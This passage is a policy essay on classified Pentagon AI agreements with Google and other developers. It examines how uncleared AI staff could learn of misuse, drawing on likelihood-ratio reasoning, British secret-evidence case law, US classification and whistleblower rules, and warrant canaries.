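Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, answered the employees in an internal memo on 28 April. "We have proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days", he wrote, according to Miller. *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports his argument that staying engaged with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies". Walker also endorsed what he called a consensus that current AI is not suited to domestic mass surveillance, or to autonomous weapons without human oversight.

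Walker shared two of the employees' concerns but did not address their main argument, that Google could not tell whether the Pentagon respected such limits. Miller notes that Walker did not explain how anyone would verify compliance on a classified network. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said the company's memo did not even explicitly acknowledge the agreement.

In February, Google quietly left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reports. Reviewers can assess a proposal for a specific weapon before the company builds anything. But with general access to Gemini, the Pentagon chooses the uses after Google delivers the model, so staff could not learn those uses from a review of the proposal.

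### Whether refusal reduces the harm

The signatories claimed that refusal would guarantee that Google took no part in the harm, which is easier to show than that refusal would prevent it. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and Google let the contract expire the following year. Palantir then took over the work, and the programme grew. The Next Web puts Maven's value to Palantir at $13 billion today, compared with a few million dollars for Google's contract.

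A single refusal would probably achieve even less in 2026. By 1 May the Pentagon had announced classified agreements with eight companies. IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal* lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Not all of these could replace Gemini, since some mainly supply chips or cloud services, but if Google had refused, the Pentagon would still have had OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok.

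Refusal might reduce harm in other ways. If the leading developers all refused together, the Pentagon would have to accept limits or use weaker models. The DeepMind researcher also worried about precedent, telling Nolan that today's models are too large and slow to run aboard a drone, but that contracts with few limits would be hard to tighten once more capable systems arrived. By this reasoning, a refusal now could matter later even if another supplier stepped in immediately. There is little evidence for this so far, since Anthropic's refusal in February did not stop its competitors from accepting the Pentagon's terms.

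An employee who mainly wants to avoid taking part in wrongdoing may not care whether a competitor replaces Google. If Google refused to supply classified networks, she would avoid taking part in any wrongdoing there, though Google would still supply Gemini to the Pentagon's three million personnel for unclassified work. An employee who wants fewer people to come to harm needs to know whether Google's involvement makes the Pentagon more careful, and she could learn that only from someone who can see how the Pentagon uses the model.

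### Whether the official overseers are informed

Michael's argument depends on elected officials being able to find out what they are supposed to control. On 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the heads of seven of the eight suppliers, all except OpenAI, asking for their contracts. She said nobody could assess the safeguards without the full text, which neither the companies nor the Pentagon had made available. She asked what queries, data and outputs the companies' cleared personnel could see, and whether safety researchers had to be "in the loop" before a use or learned of it only afterwards. She also asked whether a company could stop a use that its safety team believed had crossed a red line.

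These are almost the same questions that the Google employees had raised. Michael had invoked Congress's authority, but more than two months after the Pentagon announced the agreements, a senator was asking private companies for the basic terms. Other members may have known more, and committees may have received classified briefings that she could not mention in a public letter.

Some of the rules that Michael cited are also easier to change than he implied. He told reporters that the department had years of regulations on autonomous weapons, but in the January memorandum Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In June, Trump ordered an update to the main directive on autonomous weapons and announced that a classified annex to his own memorandum would follow. Trump's memorandum gives nobody rights to enforce in court, so anyone wronged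 would have to sue under the Constitution or some other law, and would first have to learn what had happened. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump paid only "lip service" to civil liberties.

On surveillance, Michael relied on statutes, which the Pentagon cannot waive. But legal experts told Nolan that these statutes leave room for mass surveillance through AI analysis of purchased data. The Pentagon wanted to keep some of that freedom. According to The Republic, Michael complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its model, though Anthropic disputes parts of his account. Congress has not banned the practice, but it wrote the main surveillance laws before AI could assemble scattered records into a detailed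 picture of someone's life.

If Congress and the courts are poorly informed about how the Pentagon uses the models, the most direct remedy is to inform them. Their ignorance would not give Google's researchers their authority. But it would weaken the reassurance that Michael offers staff in place of information, because he asks staff to rely on Congress and the courts for oversight.

### The points of fact in dispute

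OpenAI's defenders, the people who want independent checks, the Google signatories and the Pentagon would still disagree about values if they agreed on every fact. But each position also depends on answers to some of these questions:

- How much must an unclassified report reveal before a reasonable employee would act on it, and will the government release that much?
- When a cleared employee finds a breach, may she warn her colleagues, or only her managers and the customer?
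- Can totals and categories expose misuse that looks like ordinary data analysis?
- How often have officials' assurances of compliance proved accurate once outsiders saw the records? The Pentagon's position depends heavily on this.
- Have cleared outside reviewers obtained the records they needed, and have they been free to report findings that embarrassed the agency?
- Have Congress, the courts and inspectors general discovered abuses of secret programmes themselves, or mostly after an insider disclosed them?
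- When informed employees object, does the company or the government change course, or does another supplier simply take over the work?

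## How much a report must reveal to support an objection

Suppose a cleared colleague tells a safety researcher that nobody has broken the company's limits on classified use. If the colleague would have said the same thing after a violation, the researcher has learned nothing about whether one occurred. A report is informative only to the extent that different facts would have produced a different report. Probability theory can be used to measure this, and British and European judges have developed a related standard for people whom the state accuses on secret evidence.

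### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a report is the chance of receiving it if a violation has happened, divided by the chance of receiving it if none has. A ratio above 1 should make the researcher more suspicious and a ratio below 1 less so. To update her view, she multiplies the ratio by her earlier odds, meaning the chance of a violation divided by the chance of none:

new odds = earlier odds × (chance of this report if there was a violation ÷ chance of this report if there was none)

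Suppose a safety employee thinks there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the Pentagon used her model in a prohibited way last quarter. The channel that informs her catches only 10 percent of violations and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of quarters without one. An adverse report is therefore 10 times as likely if there was a violation as if there wasn't, so it raises her odds to 10 to 9, a chance of about 53 percent. A clean report is about 0.91 times as likely, so it lowers her estimate only to about 9 percent. If the channel caught 80 percent of violations with the same false alarm rate, an adverse report would raise her estimate to about 90 percent, and a clean one would lower it to about 2 percent.

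| What the channel can do | Chance of a violation after a clean report | Chance after an adverse report |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 10% of violations | about 9.2% | about 53% |
| Catches 80% of violations | about 2.2% | about 90% |
| Can only ever report "no violation" | 10% | never sent |

An adverse report is worth acting on even from the weak channel, but she would rarely get one. Over 1,000 such quarters there would be 100 violations. The weak channel would report 10 of them and raise 9 false alarms. The other 981 reports would be clean, and 90 of those would be wrong. Because the channel misses nine violations in ten, a clean report would not settle the matter.

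These rates are invented. A company could estimate the real detection rate by having cleared testers stage violations, with the customer's consent, and counting how many appeared in the report staff received. False alarms would be harder to measure, partly because automated counts contain errors.

Staff will also start with different estimates of the chance of a violation. A colleague who trusts the Pentagon more might put it at 1 percent. An adverse report would raise his estimate to about 45 percent if it came through the better channel, but only to about 9 percent if it came through the weak one. He and the researcher can still agree on the likelihood ratio, so they can discuss how good the channel is without first agreeing on how much to trust the government.

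### Why a channel must be able to carry bad news

If officials allow only the words "no violation" to reach staff, staff will receive those words whether or not a violation has happened. The ratio is therefore 1, and the researcher's estimate stays at 10 percent. This is true however honest her cleared colleague is and however many logs the colleague has read, because the officials would block an adverse finding.

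If no report through such a channel could raise the researcher's estimate, none should lower it, so the channel cannot reassure her either. This is because her estimate before a report must equal the average of the estimates she might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each report is. With the weak channel, for example, a 1.9 percent chance of ending at 53 percent and a 98.1 percent chance of ending at 9.2 percent average out to her original 10 percent.

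Silence can sometimes take the place of an adverse report. Suppose the colleague catches 80 percent of violations, may say "no violation" only when she believes it, and otherwise says nothing. Her silence would then be a warning, but if government reviewers also held back half of her clean statements for unrelated reasons, it would raise the researcher's estimate of the chance of a violation only from 10 to about 17 percent. Officials who understood the signal might also insist on a statement every quarter, and the colleague's duty of secrecy might forbid such signaling.

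Vague wording has much the same effect as a ban on reporting bad news. If a company reports every quarter that "some compliance issues arose and were resolved", staff can't tell whether someone mistyped an account name or carried out illegal surveillance.

### Special advocates

Since the 1990s, the British government has sometimes relied on secret evidence against people it suspects of terrorism. In *Chahal* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may need to keep intelligence from a suspect. It pointed to a Canadian procedure in which a security-cleared lawyer questioned the state's witnesses and the suspect received a summary. Britain adopted this model for deportations and later for control orders, restrictions that at their harshest came close to house arrest. *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), a judgment of the House of Lords, then the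 country's highest court, recounts this history.

In the British system, the cleared lawyer is the special advocate, a barrister appointed by a government law officer to represent the excluded person's interests. Sir Anthony Clarke, a senior appeal judge, described the work in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others* (2009). The advocate takes instructions from the excluded person only before seeing any secret material. Afterwards, the advocate can press for more documents and for summaries, and test the government's evidence.

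Once a special advocate has received the closed material, "the shutters come down", as Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, wrote in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). With a few exceptions, she then needs the court's permission to communicate with the person she represents or his ordinary lawyers. The government sees what she proposes to tell them and can object. The person may still write to her, but without permission she can only acknowledge receiving his letters. Some cases have two advocates, so that one can read the material while the other keeps talking to him. During that time, the two advocates may not discuss the material with each other.

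Ouseley had explained the drawback of this rule in 2008, while still a judge, in a passage the House of Lords later quoted. An advocate without instructions can usually test whether evidence is reliable and consistent, and can suggest innocent explanations, but she cannot supply a fact that only the suspect knows.

A cleared colleague at an AI company would have a similar difficulty. She might notice an odd series of prompts in a log that an uncleared researcher could recognise as a known way around the model's safeguards, but she could not ask him about it without describing what she had seen.

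### The gist rule

*A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) concerned people whom Britain had detained as suspected international terrorists. The European Court of Human Rights held that an advocate could not help a detainee "in any useful way" unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions.

The government could still withhold the evidence and its sources. In the court's example, a man accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates could answer with an alibi, even if he never learned who had accused him. But if the government disclosed only general assertions, and its case rested "solely or to a decisive degree" on secret material, the hearing was unfair.

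Less than four months later, nine judges of the House of Lords applied this rule to three men under control orders. The government had told one of them, AE, that he had a "considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training and activities before he came to Britain. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion, thought most of the allegations against AE were so general that he could only deny them in general terms. AF had shown that his links with the people named in the open case were innocent, but the real case against him was secret. All three men won their appeals. Lawyers use the word "gist" for the outline that a suspect must receive.

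The judges refused to make an exception where the secret evidence looked overwhelming. In the lower court, Lord Justice Sedley had warned that it is "seductively easy" to find a case unanswerable after hearing only one side. Lord Phillips was less worried about wrong results, because he believed that experienced judges and dedicated advocates could have avoided most of them under a looser rule. He still thought that a suspect kept in ignorance would resent the outcome, and that the public needed to see justice done instead of taking it on trust. An executive who tells staff that they would not object if they could see what he has seen may be right, but he is asking for the kind of trust that the judges would not require of a suspect.

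Lord Hoffmann agreed with the result only because the European ruling bound Britain. He thought that ruling was wrong and feared it would destroy the control order system. He wrote that evidence which looks irrefutable to an experienced tribunal is usually irrefutable. Lord Hope accepted that in some cases officials could not separate the details from the sources, so the government would have to drop the order. Some military programmes would present the same problem, because even a one-line description of the use could reveal the secret.

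Officials may still be able to release more than they first say they can. Baroness Hale noted in an earlier case, quoted in the 2009 judgment, that authorities elsewhere had found they could do so "if pushed".

A statement to AI staff that "the model's use raised a privacy concern" would resemble the allegation against AE. A better gist might be that an agency used the model for six weeks in the spring to assemble location histories of Americans from purchased data, that the company considered this a breach of the surveillance clause, and that the agency stopped when the company complained. This leaves out the agency's name, the targets and the purpose of the operation, but a researcher could compare it with the contract and decide whether she wanted to keep working on the model.

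### Later limits and the record in practice

British courts apply the gist rule to only some secret hearings. Ouseley explains that it protects people under serious state restrictions, such as control orders and asset freezes. The Justice and Security Act 2013 allowed secret evidence in ordinary civil claims, and the courts have commonly held that people who sue the government under it are not entitled to the same disclosure. Ouseley also cites *Tariq v Home Office*, a 2011 case about the vetting of an employee, to illustrate that the standard varies with the circumstances. It is the closest of these cases to a workplace dispute.

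If a judge refuses to let the government withhold material, the government can still keep it secret, but the judge may then bar the government from relying on it or order the government to concede a point. The government told Ouseley that it had never held material back after such a refusal.

Secret hearings have sometimes produced findings against the government. Campaign Against Arms Trade challenged British arms sales to Saudi Arabia and won in the Court of Appeal. Courts normally presume that officials have acted properly, and Ouseley thought it clear that only the secret material had overcome this presumption. The campaigners were in a similar position to AI staff who object, since they opposed what others did with British weapons and could not see the evidence themselves. But their success depended on a judge who could read the material and rule against the government.

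Other claimants learned less. Nearly all the claims for damages ended in settlements with confidential terms. Ouseley noticed that the parties tended to settle after they had worked out what the government might have to disclose, but before it disclosed anything. A settlement lets the government avoid disclosure by paying, but it does not prove that the claim was sound.

Overall, Ouseley concluded that the Act was meeting its aims, and he saw no evidence that officials had invoked national security to hide misconduct when no security interest was involved. He had read secret judgments as well as public ones, which gives this finding some weight. However, his terms of reference did not let him consider whether the procedure should exist, and as the trial judge in 2007 he had found that AF's hearing sufficiently protected AF.

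The advocates were less satisfied. Thirty-three of them made a joint submission to the review. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) introduced the submission after it was cleared for publication. According to Ouseley, the advocates complained that the government had little incentive to resolve cases quickly. They also objected to its "taint checks", which look for secrets that an advocate learned in an earlier case and might let slip to a new client. The checks could take weeks, and the government gave no reasons for the results. Ouseley thought some check of this kind was justified but wanted the government to give brief reasons. He also agreed that the advocates lacked training, support staff and a searchable database of secret judgments, and called for urgent improvements.

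The official review was very late. Parliament had required it as soon as practicable after June 2018, but Ouseley did not begin until February 2021. He finished that December, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of closed material procedure in the Justice and Security Act 2013*, but the report did not come out until November 2022. A year later the government had still not replied, as UK Human Rights Blog's *The Special Advocate* (2023) pointed out. The government replied in 2024, shortly before Parliament dissolved. The foreword to the Ministry of Justice's *The Government response to the independent report* maintained that the procedure properly balances open justice and national security.

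By then, according to The Pensive Quill (2024), 25 practising advocates, 16 of them King's Counsel, the senior rank of barrister, had told the attorney general that they would take no new appointments until the government fixed the system's defects. One advocate, Angus McCullough, had represented AN, the third man in the 2009 case. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) said he would return only if there were "concrete measures" to carry out Ouseley's recommendations. The advocates could not reveal what they had seen in secret hearings, but outsiders could infer from their public refusal that the people with access thought the system defective. Outsiders still could not tell whether any particular case had gone wrong.

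Outsiders have also found faults in the government's figures. McNamara, Lock and Hamzi (2014), in *Closed Material Proceedings Under the Justice and Security Act*, compared the first annual report on secret hearings with public information and found inconsistencies. More material became public after they published. Later reports were more detailed but took longer to appear, with delays of 17 and 10 months for the two years to June 2020. Ouseley still could not follow individual cases through them.

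### Where the comparison with staff fails

A suspect under a control order may lose much of his freedom, and European human rights law entitles him to a fair hearing before a judge. An AI researcher faces no detention and can resign. Neither that law nor the reasoning behind it gives her a right to know what the Pentagon did with her model. The gist rule therefore helps show how much information would be useful to her, but not that the government owes it to her.

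She also has no judge who can penalise secrecy. An AI company could create a weaker substitute if the government accepts a contract term that lets the company suspend service when the government blocks an agreed report.

A gist may also be less useful to her than to a suspect, who knows where he was on the dates in question and so can often tell whether an allegation is false. She knows how the model behaves but usually nothing about the operation, so she would have to rely more on whoever wrote the gist. But she does not need to prove anything in court. She might reasonably ask for a transfer if she thought there was a 50 percent chance of a serious violation, and a colleague might do so at 20 percent.

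### A five-part test

The arithmetic and the court cases suggest five questions to ask about any channel that informs uncleared staff:

1. Is it specific? A report should identify the kind of use, the limit at stake and the approximate period, in enough detail that a researcher could tell a serious breach from a clerical error.
2. Can it carry bad news? The rules should allow an adverse finding to reach staff in words that differ from those of a clean report.
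3. Is it independent? The people who look for violations should not answer to those whom a violation would embarrass, and should be able to choose which records they examine.
4. Is it timely? The report should arrive while staff or the company can still do something about the use.
5. Can staff ask follow-up questions? They should be able to send questions to someone with access and receive at least a limited answer.

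The need for independence was already in dispute before the 2013 Act passed. Parliament's human rights committee complained in a report (House of Lords) that the home secretary had shown material to the official reviewer of terrorism laws but refused to show it to some special advocates, the lawyers whose job was to challenge the government's case. Parliament therefore lacked the advocates' assessment, which the committee thought would have been the best available evidence of whether the government needed the new powers.

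British practice also shows that people who have seen secret material can put follow-up questions to someone who hasn't. Ouseley describes how the parties can agree on questions that direct a claimant to issues he needs to address without revealing the secret behind them. A cleared colleague could ask researchers about a suspicious pattern in the same way, if government reviewers approved the wording.

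A channel that cannot carry bad news fails the test, however specific or prompt its reports are. The other four qualities are matters of degree, and a channel can make up for some weaknesses in them. For example, a report that arrives a year late cannot stop the use it describes, but it can still help a researcher decide whether to work on the next model.

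## What a cleared liaison is allowed to tell colleagues

A cleared liaison could read every log and still be no use to her colleagues if she were allowed to pass on only good news. Congress and successive presidents wrote American secrecy rules to stop leaks, without planning for an employee whose job is to inform people without clearances. The rules allow her to tell colleagues some things, but her employer and the government can each prohibit most of them.

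### The agreements she signs

The liaison must sign a nondisclosure agreement with the government before she sees anything classified. If she refuses, her employer must deny her access and report the refusal, under the industrial security rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

The usual agreement is Standard Form 312. The signer promises not to reveal classified information to anyone unless she has verified that the government has authorised them to receive it, or the responsible agency has given her written permission. If she is unsure whether something is classified, she must check with an authorised official before telling an uncleared person. The promise covers conversation as well as documents, and it lasts for life unless the government releases her in writing.

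A liaison who discloses classified information without authorisation can lose her clearance and any job that depends on it, and she could go to prison. The Espionage Act sets a maximum of ten years for wilfully giving national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it, and courts have generally rejected a public-spirited motive as a defence. The law makes no exception for colleagues at the same company. Because of the need-to-know rule, even two liaisons assigned to different programmes might not be able to discuss their work with each other.

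People who handle the most sensitive intelligence sign a second agreement, Form 4414, which adds prepublication review. The signer must submit any writing that describes or may derive from such intelligence before she shows it to an unauthorised person, and the agency has up to 30 working days to respond. This would include a memo to the safety team, even if she never meant to publish it. The government enforces such agreements strictly. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's book profits because he had skipped the review, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no classified information.

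### Who can end her access

The liaison's employer can end her access most easily. Under the rule in the eCFR, a contractor may stop an employee's access solely because her current work no longer requires it. A manager who disliked her findings could therefore end her access by moving her to another project, without accusing her of anything. She would still have to keep the secrets she had learned.

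The government can also remove her. A new liaison might start on a temporary clearance, which officials can withdraw without appeal if unfavourable information about her emerges. An employee with a full clearance can usually get a hearing, but courts have been reluctant to review the outcome since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court treated clearances as a matter for the executive. Officials could also let her keep her clearance but decide that she no longer needs to know about a particular programme.

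The staff she represents have no say in these decisions. Many could not do her job, because the limited access available to non-citizens does not cover Top Secret or intelligence information.

### What she could say

No official list sorts a liaison's possible messages, but the general rules suggest how officials would probably treat them.

| Message to uncleared colleagues | Probable treatment | Reason |
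|---|---|---|
| "I spend four days a month reviewing classified use." | Allowed, unless her link to the programme is secret | It describes only her job |
| "Management turned down my request for an assistant." | Allowed by the government | It concerns the company's own staffing |
| "The published contract would not let us block such a request." | Allowed | It analyses a public text |
| "I read 400 flagged requests and found two breaches." | Needs approval | The figures come from classified records |
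| "The customer would not show me the March logs." | Needs approval | It may reveal when a programme was active |
| "An agency used the model to track Americans with purchased data." | Needs approval | Officials would have to declassify this gist |
| The text of a prompt, or the name of a target | Forbidden | It reveals the operation itself |
| "The newspaper story about last week's strike is correct." | Forbidden | A leak does not declassify information |

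The liaison needs approval to share almost anything that would give colleagues a basis for objecting. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. The liaison may challenge a decision she thinks breaks this rule, but she must not share the information until she wins. The agency should respond within 60 days, and she can go to an appeals panel if it has not responded after 120.

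A cleared liaison may be freer to speak inside the company than in public. A standard clause in defence contracts forbids the contractor to release even unclassified information about the contract outside its own organisation without permission, but does not restrict sharing that information internally. The AI companies' prototype agreements may have different terms, and a company can add its own confidentiality rules.

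### Whether "I am not satisfied" could be classified

An official cannot classify a statement just because it is unwelcome. Under the executive order, the information must belong to the government or be under its control, and it must concern a listed subject, such as military operations or intelligence methods. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosing it could cause.

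A liaison who covers thirty programmes and announces once a quarter that she is not satisfied reveals almost nothing about any of them. If she covers only one programme and makes the announcement the morning after an airstrike, her colleagues could infer that the military used the model in the strike. The order lets officials classify a combination of harmless facts that together reveal a secret, so a statement that was unclassified when she first made it could be classified when she repeats it later.

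The duty to check doubtful cases would probably matter more than the definition. A cautious liaison would ask before she spoke, and an official who feared embarrassment could take weeks to answer. She would do better to ask officials to approve both "I am satisfied" and "I am not satisfied" before she had anything to report. They could still withdraw their approval, but they would then have to explain why a sentence they had already approved was now secret.

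Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave a warning of this kind in May 2011. He told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. Two years later, Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Wyden had alerted the public without disclosing the secret, but his listeners could not tell what the warning was about. The Constitution also protects senators from prosecution for what they say in the chamber, a protection a liaison would not have.

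### Senator Rockefeller's letter

Another senator, John D. Rockefeller IV, had faced the liaison's difficulty eight years earlier. He became vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003, and officials began to brief him on a secret NSA programme that intercepted communications without court orders. As late as October 2002, 13 of the committee's 15 members did not know the programme existed.

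On 17 July 2003, after his second briefing, Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney. The Washington Times (2005) reported that he wrote by hand because he could not share the information with his staff or put it on his office computer. He told Cheney that he was not a technician or a lawyer and could not consult anyone who was, so he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, "much less endorse" it. He kept a copy of the letter in the committee's offices as a record.

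*Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee* (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014) is the fullest account, but his own staff wrote it and would naturally favour him. They recount that Rockefeller sought advice from the committee's Democratic staff director without telling the director what the briefing had covered. Cheney never replied to Rockefeller. Apart from one emergency meeting in March 2004, officials did not brief the committee's leaders on the programme again before 2005.

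A lawyer with proper access soon found the kind of problem that Rockefeller could not assess. In the autumn of 2003 Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Justice Department office that advises the executive on the law, began to re-examine the programme's legal basis, and he concluded that one part of the programme was legally doubtful. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify the programme, and President Bush withdrew authority for the bulk collection of internet metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. A liaison who sees a summary but cannot consult a cleared lawyer or engineer would, like Rockefeller, be unable to assess such problems.

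Officials also used the briefings as evidence of consent. According to a draft report by the NSA's inspector general that Snowden leaked, the agency's director, Michael Hayden, decided to continue the programme partly because the members of Congress he had briefed on 10 March 2004 supported it. When *The New York Times* exposed the programme in December 2005, the administration argued that it had the full support of Congress.

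Rockefeller released his letter four days after that story appeared, once Hayden had confirmed that it contained no classified information. The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, said he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*. Rockefeller disputed this. The letter proves that he recorded his doubts at the time, but not how hard he pressed them afterwards.

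Hayden's answer is the best available evidence that a cleared person can express serious concern without revealing a secret. But he gave it after the president had acknowledged the programme, and nobody knows whether officials would have cleared the same letter in July 2003, when the programme's existence was still secret. A liaison should therefore ask for a classification decision on the day she writes, so that management cannot later cite her silence as approval.

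### Cleared directors of foreign-owned contractors

American law already has a standing role for people who know things their company's owners are not allowed to know. When a foreign firm owns an American defence contractor, the Pentagon may let the contractor do classified work under a special security agreement. The owner can be represented on the board but cannot hold a majority or see classified information without authorisation. Cleared American citizens, called outside directors, also sit on the board and protect that information.

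Like uncleared AI staff, the foreign owner depends on people who cannot tell it everything. But the directors watch the owner on the government's behalf, whereas a liaison would watch the government for the staff. *Industrial Security*, an archived Defense Security Service page, instructs the directors to make sure that the security agency learns of any known attempt to violate the agreement.

Many cleared overseers did little, even with the government behind them. *Defense Industrial Security* (1996), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, examined 14 contractors with foreign owners or large foreign shareholders and found cleared overseers actively involved at only two. Typical overseers attended four meetings a year and checked that the company had security policies, but not whether anyone followed them. When government officials suggested closer monitoring at two companies, some overseers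 refused, saying that people who had held important positions should not have to do such detailed work. An earlier government survey, which GAO cites, found that the most successful overseers had set up their own ways of checking and that those who relied on management did worse. These findings are 30 years old, and the auditors measured the overseers' effort without determining whether any secrets had reached the owners.

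One episode suggests how a liaison could protect a worried colleague. A company's security officer wanted a new control, but the president overruled him. The officer complained to the outside directors, who agreed with him, required the control and let management believe the idea had come from the directors.

It is hard to tell a pretext from a real reason for dismissal. At another company, the foreign owners replaced two presidents in a row. The first claimed that they had removed him for trying to enforce the security agreement. The owners blamed poor business results, and the outside directors agreed with them.

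At that time, most special security agreements let the owners replace any director for any reason, though new standard language would require the government's approval. Three decades later, companies had the opposite complaint. *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* (Brower and Capito, 2025), a lawyers' guide, discusses how difficult it is to remove a problematic outside director who may complain to the government. A liaison would need similar protection from removal, but it should come from a committee of independent company directors rather than the government, because her findings would often concern the government.

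*How FOCI Boards Work*, a commercial guide from ISI Defense, says the rules also require the directors to be "completely disinterested", with no earlier involvement with the company or its owner. OpenAI's embedded engineers and cleared researchers would fail that requirement, since they work for the company whose product they would be checking.

### What an ombuds office would add

Some organisations employ an ombuds, a confidential adviser whom staff can consult about a problem without making a formal complaint. Howard (2022), in *What Is an Organizational Ombuds*, lists four principles for the role: independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality.

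Under the draft standards in the International Ombuds Association's *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022), an independent ombuds reports to the highest authority possible, chooses her own staff, manages her own budget and holds no other post that could compromise her. She may also raise a concern on her own initiative. A liaison with the same independence would not report to the executive who sells models to the Pentagon.

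In other respects, the ombuds is a poor model for the liaison. An ombuds sees only the information the law permits, does not advocate for anyone and does not conduct formal investigations, whereas staff want a liaison who takes their side and inspects the logs. Her confidentiality protects the people who consult her but does not entitle them to learn what she knows. Ombuds also insist that telling them about a problem does not notify the organisation, so a researcher who reported a flaw in the safety stack only to an ombuds could not later claim to have formally warned the company.

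A company could solve this by appointing an ombuds to receive staff questions in confidence and a cleared reviewer to investigate them. It could instead give one person the independence of an ombuds and the duties of an investigator, though she would not be an ombuds as the profession defines the role.

The ombuds profession's rules are still developing. The International Ombuds Association (IOA) overhauled its standards in 2022 and was seeking final comments on further changes in June 2026, according to its *Clarifications to the IOA SOPs and Code of Ethics*. The IOA also announced that the American Bar Association had urged states in February 2026 to enact a model law on ombuds offices. Such a law could strengthen an ombuds's position within a company, but no state can override federal secrecy rules.

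### Reporting wrongdoing to inspectors general and Congress

A liaison who finds evidence of a crime can lawfully report it to Congress or to an inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct within an agency. Standard Form 312 itself preserves that right.

Section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code protects employees of Pentagon contractors from retaliation for reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of law related to a defence contract, gross mismanagement or waste, an abuse of authority or a serious danger to the public. An employee may report to an inspector general, a member of Congress, the officials who manage the contract, or a person at her own company whose job is to investigate misconduct. If the company fires her for it, she has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general. The department can order the company to reinstate her with back pay,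 and she can sue if the department refuses or takes too long.

The statute gives her no new right to disclose secrets, so she must still share them through a secure channel with someone authorised to receive them. It is also unclear whether the statute covers the AI companies' prototype agreements, because it refers to contracts and grants, and these agreements fall outside the ordinary procurement rules.

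Separate laws cover work for intelligence agencies. In 2018 Congress extended protection to their contractors' employees who report to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, and barred officials from revoking those employees' clearances in retaliation. A 1998 law lets contractors' employees at these agencies bring an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the committees. OpenAI's liaison would probably rely on section 4701, because the Pentagon has affirmed that its intelligence agencies will not use the company's services under the present agreement.

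These routes exist to expose wrongdoing, but much of what worries AI staff may be lawful. The 1998 law expressly excludes differences of opinion about public policy. If an agency lawfully analysed purchased data in a way that crossed a company's red line, the liaison might have nothing an inspector general would investigate. The inspectors' independence is also open to question because President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

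None of these lists of recipients includes uncleared colleagues. The liaison might be able to tell them she had made a report, without describing it, but the timing could raise the same difficulty as saying "I am not satisfied". An investigation might take a year, and staff might never learn the result.

### A signed statement whose absence warns

Some internet companies have tried to warn users of secret government demands for data with a "warrant canary", a regular statement that the company has not received one. If a demand arrives, the company stops publishing the statement. Reddit stated in its transparency report for 2014 that it had never received a national security letter, a type of secret demand by the FBI. It left this statement out of its report for 2015. When users asked why, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, replied that he had been advised to say nothing either way.

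A liaison could sign a similar statement each quarter: "I had the access I asked for, and I found no use that broke the company's limits." If she could not sign it truthfully, she would leave it unsigned. Her colleagues would learn that something was wrong, but not whether she had found a breach or merely lost access to the logs. Separate statements about access and breaches would distinguish these cases, but would also reveal more to anyone trying to infer the secret.

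If a liaison agrees with colleagues that withholding her signature will signal a concern, prosecutors could argue that her silence communicates information just as words do, and that planning it shows she intended to. She could answer that it conveyed only her opinion. American courts have not settled whether the government can force a company to keep publishing a warrant canary (a statement that it has received no secret order) after the statement becomes false. A liaison's position is weaker than a company's because she has personally promised secrecy in return for access. The safest course is to get the government's agreement to the signal in advance. The signal is then most useful where officials will tolerate a missing signature but would not approve an unfavorable statement.

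Management could defeat the system without forcing anyone to lie by replacing a liaison who is about to withhold her signature with someone who will sign. Suppose, as before, that a researcher puts the chance of a violation at 10 percent. Suppose also that the statement fails to appear in 80 percent of quarters with a violation, and that illness or slow review delays it in 5 percent of the others. The table shows what the researcher should believe as replacement becomes more common.

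| Unwilling signers whom management replaces | Chance of a violation if the statement appears | Chance if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 2% | 64% |
| Half | about 7% | 47% |
| All | about 10% | 0% |

In the last case, only illness or delay ever keeps the statement from appearing.

Staff can recover much of the lost information if they know who signed. If the liaison serves a fixed three-year term, staff could take an early replacement as a warning. The company could also let her make a last statement in approved words, such as "I did not ask to leave". These precautions would not help if management chose a compliant person from the start.

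### Terms that would make the role more than a title

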